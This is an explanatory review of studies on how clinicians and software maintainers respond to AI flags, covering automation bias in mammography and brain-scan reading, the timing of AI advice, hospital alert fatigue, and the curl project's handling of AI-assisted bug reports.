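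### Why silence did more harm than false marks

An experienced radiologist can examine a falsely marked spot and reject it within seconds. When the AI marks nothing, she has to search both breasts as thoroughly as she would without AI to check its result, which is the work she may hope it will save her. Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate on missed cancers as a sign of reduced search effort.

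But the ease of checking a mark explains only why false marks did little harm, not why readers did better on these cases with the AI than without it. The scores may be part of the reason. Without the AI, the typical reader had wrongly recalled 11 of these 14 healthy women, so the images must have looked suspicious to people too. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the images unaided, but only two did when they saw the marks. A radiologist who was already worried about a patch of tissue may have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. If so, both results have the same cause, since readers recalled fewer women whenever the AI's output seemed to suggest less cause for concern than they had seen themselves.

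Readers may also have brought expectations from ordinary screening, where cases the AI leaves unflagged are nearly always free of cancer. In this test, 14 of the 20 unflagged cases were cancers, so the AI's NPV was only 30%, while its PPV was 65%. By Meyer's standard, readers who knew this would have searched the unflagged cases more carefully than the rest. The readers seem to have relaxed instead, as they reasonably might in a clinic. The experiment can therefore show how readers respond when the AI misses a cancer, but not how often this would happen in practice.

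### False marks and inexperienced readers

False marks did more harm in an experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans. Three were trainees with a year or less of experience reading brain scans, three were qualified radiologists and three were specialists in brain imaging. Half of the scans had at least one false AI mark, often on a harmless loop in a blood vessel. Each radiologist read every scan once with the AI and once without it, and rated whether each artery had an aneurysm, from "certainly not present" to "certainly present".

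| Readers | "Certainly no aneurysm" without the false mark | "Certainly no aneurysm" with the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 ratings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the inexperienced group's ratings changed significantly. At the locations the AI falsely marked, this group recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI and nine times without it. Some increase in suspicion is reasonable because a mark is evidence, and a trainee who moves from "certainly not" to "likely not" may be updating correctly. But the extra scans are a real drawback. The AI also helped this group, which found every aneurysm with it and 69% without it.

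The contrast with Taib's readers fits the idea that knowledge protects people from false marks. A specialist can recognise a harmless loop in a marked vessel, while a trainee may be unable to rule out an aneurysm. Knowledge helps less when the AI flags nothing, because a radiologist can't apply it to a place she hasn't looked at. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience did not fully protect against wrong AI advice.

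Other differences between the two studies could matter. Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original scan, and had first shown them five correct examples to build trust. They selected the scans to test false marks, so they could not compare the harm from marks with the harm from their absence. Many of their readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Two said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted that anything was there. Legal risk is the kind of personal penalty McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

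### Fixed order, few readers and tiny differences in gaze

Taib's readers all worked without AI first and with it second, so anything else that changed between the sessions could have affected the results. Both main findings are drops in recalls. With AI, the typical reader recalled four or five fewer of the 14 women whose cancers the AI missed, and two or three fewer of the 14 with false marks. Readers who had become more reluctant to recall anyone would show the same pattern, but they should also have recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI marked correctly. Gaze on correctly marked cases did not change. This is only weak evidence against a general change in how people read, because a reader can become stricter about recalls without looking at the images differently.

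The size of the drop is also uncertain because it is based on ten readers and 14 missed cancers, so a few unusually visible or subtle tumours could shift it considerably. Hall reports that the readers had little experience with AI, and they might react differently after months of use. But in an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers used to a good system may not notice when an update makes it worse.

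*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that in real screening, a missed cancer goes unnoticed unless it appears on a later scan or the woman develops symptoms. Researchers so have good reason to include many AI errors in a test. But two-thirds of the women in Taib's set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *The message matters* cites evidence of this effect among expert mammogram readers in a clinical setting. Sensitivity in a clinic could therefore be lower than in Taib's test, with or without AI.

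The gaze data are too weak to explain the fall in sensitivity. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases without marks, which comes to about 12 fixations at 0.47 per second and 11 at 0.44. Losing one fixation seems unlikely to nearly halve the number of cancers found, unless that fixation would have landed on the tumour. The average fixation rate over the whole case can't settle this, because it doesn't show where the reader looked.

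Alternatively, readers may have seen many of these tumours but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. Such decision errors need not change the number of fixations. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants in one experiment were more likely to mistake cancers for benign masses when an incorrect CAD mark was present, although the same laboratory has not always found this effect. Sorting the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, as Gommers and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations. If most were decision errors, telling radiologists to search more widely would help little.

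### A test in random order

A second experiment in Gommers's thesis deals with the problem of fixed order by varying the order at random between readers. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms three times: once without AI, once with the risk category displayed and the marks available on request, and once with everything visible from the start. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the AI had given a cancer a low score or a healthy woman a high one.

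On cases the AI scored well, its help raised radiologists' AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. On the 48 cases it scored badly, their AUC fell from 0.38 to 0.23 with marks on request and to 0.21 with everything visible. Both falls were statistically significant. Even the unaided AUC was below 0.5, the level of chance, so these cases misled radiologists as well as the AI.

For cancers with misleadingly low scores, sensitivity was 27% without AI, 20% with marks on request and 12% with everything visible. These falls were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the percentages imply only nine such cancers. Still, they mean that radiologists using AI missed between a quarter and just over half of the cancers they would have caught alone, compared with a little under half for Taib's readers. Specificity on healthy women with high scores slipped from 60% to 57%, a change well within chance,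 so the improvement on false alarms did not recur. This experiment, which used a random order, therefore gives some support to the view that the AI's silence causes harm, but none to the apparent benefit from false marks.

If readers using the imaginary screening system that caught 40 of 50 cancers lost sensitivity on the ten it missed, as Taib's readers did, they would find about four of those ten instead of seven. At the rates from Gommers's second experiment, they would find one or two instead of about three. To make up for Taib's larger loss, readers would need to raise their sensitivity on the 40 flagged cancers by about eight percentage points. In Gommers's first experiment, readers gained about six points on cancers that the AI rated as very high risk. This calculation combines results from different test sets, so it can't show whether AI support saves lives or leads to more deaths.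 It suggests that even a system with few misses could lose much of its benefit if readers stop finding the cancers it misses.

Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to call up the marks on request, but delaying the marks in this way made almost no difference to overall accuracy, with AUCs of 0.830 and 0.829. In both conditions, the risk category appeared as soon as the case opened, so radiologists saw the AI's assessment before they could form their own judgement.

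## The PRAIM study: an alert shown only after the radiologist has decided

PRAIM, a study in the German breast screening programme, used software that shows an alert only after the radiologist has assessed the examination. The alert appears if the radiologist has called the examination unsuspicious but the AI considers it highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women screened with this software between July 2021 and February 2023 with 201,079 screened without it.

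In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer. Only one radiologist did so in 152,970 of the 260,739 AI-supported examinations.

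### A tag before the reading and an alert after it

The software, Vara MG, gives two signals. One AI model, tuned to miss very few cancers, picks out the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total. The software tags these as "normal" in the worklist, so a radiologist sees the tag before she opens the images. A second model, tuned to avoid false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these images without any marks from the software. An alert called the "safety net" appears only if she reports nothing suspicious. It marks the region the AI identified as suspicious and prompts her to reconsider. She can accept the alert by changing her assessment, or reject it.

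The radiologist's first reading is not completely independent of the AI, because she can see from the missing "normal" tag that the AI has not cleared the examination, though not whether or where it found something. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in about one in 64 women without the tag and one in 7,700 with it.

### From 3,959 triggered alerts to 204 cancers

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the stage before |
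|---|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% of AI-supported examinations |
| Alert shown, because the radiologist saw nothing suspicious | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. So at least 9.1% of all the alerts shown were for women with cancer. The true share may be higher, because some of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may also have had cancer.

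The design also leads radiologists who judge the AI by its alerts alone to underestimate it. No alert appears when the AI and the radiologist both spot a tumour, so she never sees the AI's easiest successes. An alert appears only when the AI disagrees with her, and it is wrong more often in those cases.

The 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were similar (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). The alert could therefore account for most of the additional cancers found. The researchers write that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alert. That is probably true of most of them, but the published counts don't show how often the second radiologist had already reported something suspicious.

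Of the 204 cancers found through alerts, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, meaning abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The share in the control group was 17%. Some cases of ductal carcinoma in situ would never have become dangerous, so diagnosing them does not help the patient.

### The 1,156 rejected alerts

Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because a woman whose radiologist rejected the alert normally had no further tests unless the other radiologist had concerns. The rejected alerts would include about 219 cancers if they were right as often as the accepted ones, and about seven if these women had the same risk as the average woman screened. The true number is probably between the two, because radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing alerts.

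Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Radiologists may have been too strict, discounting alerts by demanding more evidence before acting on them than before acting on their own suspicions. But averages are weak evidence about borderline cases. The same figures could arise if most alerts were either obviously right or obviously wrong, and radiologists sorted them well.

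Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up, when some missed cancers would have been found. The Swedish MASAI trial, which used AI differently, has produced similar follow-up. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, doctors diagnosed cancer between screening rounds in 82 of 53,043 women screened with AI and 93 of 52,872 screened without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial also changed how many radiologists read each examination, so it can't isolate the effect of marks on the image.

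### Cancers among examinations tagged "normal"

Radiologists still followed up some examinations tagged "normal". Of the 154,891 women in the AI group with this tag, they sent 8,032 women's examinations to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found cancer in 20. These 20 cases are not enough to calculate the tag's negative predictive value, because they exclude cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

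The software also classified the control group's examinations, but did not display the result in the ordinary viewer. Among the 107,164 it classed as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers. At that rate, they should have found about 36 among the tagged examinations in the AI group, but they found 20. The tag could have caused this shortfall by making them less careful. But less careful radiologists should also have recalled fewer women, and they recalled 1.2% of the tagged women in the AI group, compared with 1.1% of the equivalent women in the control group. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination might also have switched to the ordinary viewer to report it, which would have moved the cancer into the control group. With so few cancers, the gap is also close to what chance could produce. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts helped them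 find many more.

Radiologists made 95 recalls for each of those 20 cancers, compared with about seven per cancer in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The reading workload would have fallen by 57%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. They also suggest that the tag may put automation bias to good use by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women.

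### Why the reading times do not measure attention

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those with neither signal and 99 seconds for safety-net examinations. These differences don't show how much the tag and the alert changed radiologists' attention. The AI tags the examinations that look most clearly healthy, and radiologists would read many of those quickly anyway. When Gommers's radiologists read the same low-risk examinations with and without AI, the AI saved them only about five seconds on average. The 99 seconds can include a first reading, an alert and a second look at the marked region, so the procedure itself accounts for some of the extra time.

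Radiologists also chose which viewer to use for each examination, and they could see the tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which could list them in sequence for quick reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because annotations did not transfer well between viewers, which was awkward at consensus conferences, and because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study. The researchers could not record reading times in the ordinary viewer, so they had no unaided times for comparison. Unlike Gommers and Taib, they did not track radiologists' eyes.

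This habit also left the control group with more than its share of cancers. To correct for it, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations whose radiologists were about equally likely to use either viewer, given the AI's classification. They estimated that the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). A placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, found almost none. The correction seems to have worked, but it protects against bias less well than random assignment would. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and took part in its design and writing.

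### Advice before or after a first judgement

No group in PRAIM saw the same alert at the start of a reading, so the study can't show whether delaying it helped. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could change their answers.

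| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right (clearest findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong (clearest findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who decided first were somewhat less likely to be misled by the AI's errors, but they also benefited less from its correct advice. Overall accuracy was 91% with immediate advice and 90% with delayed advice, while the AI alone scored 94%. Both groups took about the same time. For findings that needed urgent care, radiologists agreed with a flag almost equally often in either order, perhaps because they examined these findings more carefully in both cases.

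The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which is about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported something the AI had not flagged (6% of such findings, against 11% in the other group). This group had only eight people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they fit the worry that people defend a view once they have stated it.

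PRAIM's radiologists accepted 48% of their alerts, about ten times the rate in the veterinary study, probably because of differences in what the radiologists had to do. A veterinary radiologist who had finished a case received 33 scores, most of which matched her reading, and had to reopen the case to deal with the rest. PRAIM's software showed an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations, only when its result strongly conflicted with the radiologist's, and marked a location in the image. Accepting the alert also committed the radiologist to little, because a consensus conference would make the final decision. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, but the comparison suggests that advice can still be effective when it comes after the radiologist has decided.

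People can resist late advice even when they have not yet submitted an answer. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched contestants on a British game show promise to share a prize, and guessed who would try to steal it. An algorithm flagged four of the 20 videos, three of them correctly. Flags shown before a video increased the gap between participants' predictions for likely stealers and likely sharers more than fivefold, and improved accuracy. Flags shown after the video had a much weaker effect and did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants had only thought about their guess by then. The timing did not change how accurate participants believed the algorithm to be, but those who saw the flags late were more confident in their own ability.

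Newer experiments have found smaller effects of order, or none. In a randomised trial with 70 doctors, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared a customised version of the chatbot GPT-4 as a first and as a second opinion on written cases. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* found that the timing of advice made no difference to performance in a deepfake detection task.

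In the doctors' trial, asking the doctor to commit first also made the AI's opinion less independent. Doctors in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the chatbot, which had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases. When the chatbot went first, its list included all three diagnoses that doctors had reached on their own in 3% of cases. PRAIM avoided this problem because its software classified the images before the radiologists reported on them.

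### Keeping a first judgement without having to defend it

Recording people's first answers makes any later change visible, which can discourage them from changing their answers. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 people to identify blurred images, then showed them an AI's answer and let them switch. Half knew that a researcher would review on a video call how often they had switched to the AI's answer. This half switched 4.5 percentage points less often than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate, although their pay depended only on being right. Logging each accepted alert at a hospital might similarly discourage radiologists from accepting alerts if they believe that accepting many makes them look weak. Rejecting alerts is also risky for them, since a log would show when they had overruled a correct warning.

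Advice can also arrive too late to affect a decision. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made decisions about simulated medical emergencies, and the recommendation often appeared after they had chosen. The system had an incorrect recommendation for 102 decisions, but in 31 of them participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. They switched to a wrong answer after seeing it in only two of the 102. The delay protected them from bad advice, but it would also have kept them from seeing good advice. A late alert suits screening better because the radiologist can take another minute.

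If the only aim is to get people to use advice from a system that is usually right, the experiments slightly favour showing it early. But in breast screening, Taib's and Gommers's results suggest that early output makes radiologists more likely to overlook the cancers the AI misses. PRAIM's alert is a reasonable compromise because it shows the AI's most specific output only when the radiologist would otherwise have cleared the woman. Its weakness is that the radiologist who made the first decision also decides whether to pursue the alert.

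*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tested a way around this, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. In all ten datasets, from fields including medical diagnosis and misinformation, this was more accurate than giving the AI's advice to the first person, because people were poor at telling the AI's correct advice from its mistakes. In PRAIM, it would mean sending the 1,156 rejected alerts to another radiologist. Discussing them all at consensus conferences would have added less than 4% to the 32,341 conferences the AI group already had. But a panel can discount an AI's flag too, as the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial found.

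## Hospital alerts and AI bug reports: flags that outnumber the people who check them

PRAIM's radiologists rarely saw an alert, but doctors in other fields may see several for each patient. Prescribing software warns them about drug interactions and allergies, and the patient's record opens with reminders about vaccines and blood tests. Doctors dismiss, or override, most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that put override rates between 49% and 96%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that people respond less to alerts when they receive many.

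### Lack of time and learned dismissal

Alert fatigue can arise in two ways. A doctor may have too little time to read all her alerts, so she dismisses some unread. Or she may have learned that a certain alert is rarely useful, so she dismisses it even when she has time to read it, much like laboratory participants who stopped answering false alarms.

If doctors miss alerts because they are short of time, they will probably miss useful and useless ones alike, and respond to more alerts on quiet days. Doctors who have learned to dismiss an alert will probably keep dismissing it on quiet days, and start responding only if it becomes more informative. Deleting useless alerts should help in both cases, so we can't tell from its success which explanation is right.

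Ancker and colleagues tested similar ideas using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who saw more patients a year were no less likely to accept an alert, which counts against the simplest version of the time explanation. But a yearly total is a poor measure of haste, since a part-time doctor can be just as rushed during each visit. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of her reminders when she gets three per visit would accept 14% when she gets four and about 10% when she gets five, so she would accept fewer in total as the number grew. However, this estimate comes from comparing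 different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable.

Repeated alerts were also associated with lower acceptance. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts had already appeared for the same patient and clinician that year. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 10% lower for every five percentage points more of repeats they received. Ancker and colleagues classify this as overload, because sorting out uninformative alerts takes effort, but it fits learned dismissal at least as well. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. Many were probably right to, since a doctor who has already decided that a drug combination is safe for a patient learns little from the same warning when she renews the prescription.

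Ancker and colleagues could follow six new reminders for long enough to test whether clinicians respond well to an alert at first and then less as it becomes familiar. Acceptance rose early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. An earlier study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial did find a decline, with the response rate falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may judge a reminder system as a whole, in which case a poor opinion of the old reminders would lower their response to a new one from the start and leave little room for a later decline.

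### What an override rate leaves out

An override is a mistake only if the alert deserved a response. Doctors often know things about a patient that the software can't read from the record, and Ancker and colleagues write that many overrides are appropriate for this reason. They had no practical way to judge more than a million alerts individually, so their results can't show whether tired clinicians were overriding alerts that deserved a response.

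The most direct evidence cited comes from a small study of warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts dangerously with many drugs. Expert reviewers read patients' charts and identified the cases where they considered it inappropriate for doctors to have overridden a warning. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This supports the overload explanation, because the doctors were dismissing alerts that mattered.

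Override rates can also fall without any change in behaviour. At a children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug interaction alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose they had accepted seven of 100 alerts, and the hospital had then removed 50 that everyone overrode. They would still accept seven of the remaining 50, so the override rate would fall to 86%. They would save the time spent on the removed alerts but would not give the rest any more attention.

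Alert fatigue remains common in hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a recent review, covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and similar signs. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and mainly positive in 14. Nurses who received many false alerts sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and in some cases staff switched alarms off on purpose.

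Interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* suggest that staff who have learned to dismiss alerts may not feel fatigued by them. One participant said the record system gave no effective alerts, so staff didn't rely on them and "there's no fatigue involved there". A survey that asks staff how tired they are of alerts would miss people like this. Others said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Even a correct alert may appear when nobody wants to act on it.

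### Flags that radiologists came to accept

Experience can also make people more willing to act on flags. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system who read scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, the software moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows a bright orange alert with a preview of the suspicious region. Scans without a flag keep their place and get a grey indicator.

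Radiologists agreed with 84% of the flags and 97% of the clear results. They rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. If they had been learning to dismiss flags, the rate would have risen. One likely reason it didn't is that most of these flags were right, so radiologists who checked them had little cause to start ignoring them. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that automation bias could produce the same decline. The radiologists could see the AI's answer when they made their diagnoses, so their agreement isn't an independent measure of its accuracy.

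Flagged scans went to the front of the queue, yet the average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours for patients with a clot, while the average for all scans stayed at 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists spent longer reviewing flagged findings. But 24 minutes is a lot of extra time for one scan, and the measured time also includes any wait for the scan itself. Workloads also grew, as the number of scans rose by 16% and the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 a month to 10.4. Death rates among patients hardly changed.

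Radiologists still differed widely after five years. Some rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. If they were reading similar scans, either the sceptics were missing clots or the others were diagnosing clots that weren't there. Some of the extreme rates may be due to chance, because a radiologist who reads ten of these scans a month sees few flags. Radiologists' years of experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI.

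The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Radiologists who inspected about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while those who inspected 8% and those who inspected 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the radiologists who inspected the fewest alerts were bypassing the AI, while those who inspected the most were examining its flags closely and rejecting some. A hospital that looked only at agreement rates would see no difference between these two groups.

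### LungIMPACT: half a day saved on a six-week wait

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether moving AI-flagged X-rays up the queue gets patients diagnosed sooner. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested from five English NHS trusts. The AI was available throughout, but it moved X-rays with suspected abnormalities to the front of the radiologists' queue only on randomly chosen days.

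| Median time | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Until the radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| X-ray to CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Until cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first row shows a benefit. The differences in the other rows were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. The wait for a CT scan looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because it covers everyone who had a scan, most of whom did not have cancer. The trial included only 558 cancers, so its results are consistent with prioritisation making diagnosis anywhere from 17% faster to 16% slower.

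But faster reports could never have saved much time. The wait for a report was only about two of the 46 days, so even an instant report would have cut the total by about 4%. Radiologists did report sooner, but Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, that the delay came from everything after the report, such as telling the patient, booking the CT scan and finding a clinic slot. Under NHS guidance, patients with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours. Only 477 CT scans in the whole trial happened that quickly.

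The AI may have been more useful in cases where its result differed from the radiologist's. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the AI had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report mentioned no abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the radiologist had also reported one. Part of that gap probably exists because the tumours were harder to see, so a second look would not have closed it completely.

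A second look would also create work. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, about 30% of the total, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in 24% of those disagreements. If hospitals reviewed every disagreement, they would read about 530 X-rays for each of the 53 cancers, though they could reduce this by skipping cases that only the radiologist had found abnormal. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, Woznitza and colleagues recommend that a person immediately review any X-ray the AI flags, with further tests if the reviewer agrees. They advise against using AI only to reorder the queue in this setting.

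### How worthless reports wore down the curl team

People who maintain software receive flags in the form of bug reports. Some describe vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. He writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2025, its security team had seven people, most of whom worked on curl only part-time.

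From 2019, the curl project paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts that 15% of the first 477 reports described vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. The team could reject the worst reports in minutes, but long, plausible ones took far more work to disprove. Stenberg was already worried that the problem would get worse as the bad reports became more convincing.

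Language models made such reports easy to produce. In 2025, about a fifth of submissions were what Stenberg called "AI slop", and the share of all reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours on each report. Even if three people spent only half an hour each, finding one real vulnerability now took 30 hours of work instead of about 10, because the team had to read 20 reports instead of six or seven. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

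In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), written when the problem was at its worst, Stenberg says that someone on the team still replied to a new report within an hour on average. Based on the alarm experiments, we would expect slower replies or none. A missed vulnerability could harm a huge number of users, and the team was able to check each claim against the code.

The project tried to reduce the number of bad reports instead. It ended its rewards at the end of January 2026 and said it would ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg suspected that money was attracting people who pasted in whatever a chatbot told them, though he also thought many of them sincerely believed they were helping.

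The bad reports did not turn Stenberg against AI tools in general. In 2025, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible bugs that he had also found with AI. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings" and had already made 22 fixes when he wrote the note that Willison quotes in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*.

### When the reports became good

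Ordinary submissions improved in the spring of 2026. The share that proved to be vulnerabilities returned to about 15%, according to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), while the number of reports doubled. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that worthless reports had practically disappeared, although all of the hundreds received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Some readers had urged him to ignore all such reports on principle, but he refused because a vulnerability endangers curl's users no matter who or what found it.

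Better reports made the shortage of time worse. In 2025, the team got three or four a week. In his weekly letter of October 24, 2026, Stenberg describes getting about ten a day over a weekend and the days after it, which took up most of his week. Thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting, and the project had published 24 others with a single release earlier that month.

The team responded by changing its rules for everyone. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that people should report less serious vulnerabilities publicly, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. He also planned to reject more claims about faults that would almost never occur in practice, such as those that depend on bizarre combinations of settings. Under the rule for when to act on a flag, the change is reasonable even if the reports are accurate. Little is lost by missing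 a fault that harms nobody, while treating it as a vulnerability creates work for the maintainers and for everyone who has to install the fix.

These rules soon applied to a large batch of reports. The AI company Anthropic offers to scan open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and curl signed up. On November 5, curl received 45 findings at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts, which differ greatly from those on the early human reports.

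| | First 477 reports, 2019–2024 | Anthropic's 45 findings, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 15% | 11% |
| Ordinary bugs | 19% | 80% |
| Neither | 65% | 9% |

The PPV of this batch is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as hits, and 91% if any real fault in the code counts. The lower figure is also partly due to curl's stricter rules, which led the team to reject some claims it would once have accepted. One finding was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

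Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but much too long, and that they far too often described findings as vulnerabilities. Some of the suggested fixes were almost right, but people usually had to write their own. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later. Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings continued to be so trivial.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

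The same backlog exists across open-source software. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities with its most capable models, and by November 2 it had counted 37,966 possible ones. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analyzed the company's public ledger, which showed 217 fixed vulnerabilities and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

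The count of fixes is probably too low. Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that Anthropic's own dashboard counted 629 findings for which maintainers, including some who never answered the report, had released a fix. That is about 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported. The dashboard's count also grew faster. Garrity stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's total rose by 208, from the 421 he had given in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

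Reports still arrived much faster than fixes. The ledger gained roughly 2,800 reported findings over those two months, or about 13 for each new fix on the dashboard. Many of the findings were recent, so a low share of fixes is partly to be expected. Both critics have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen's site runs a rival scanner.

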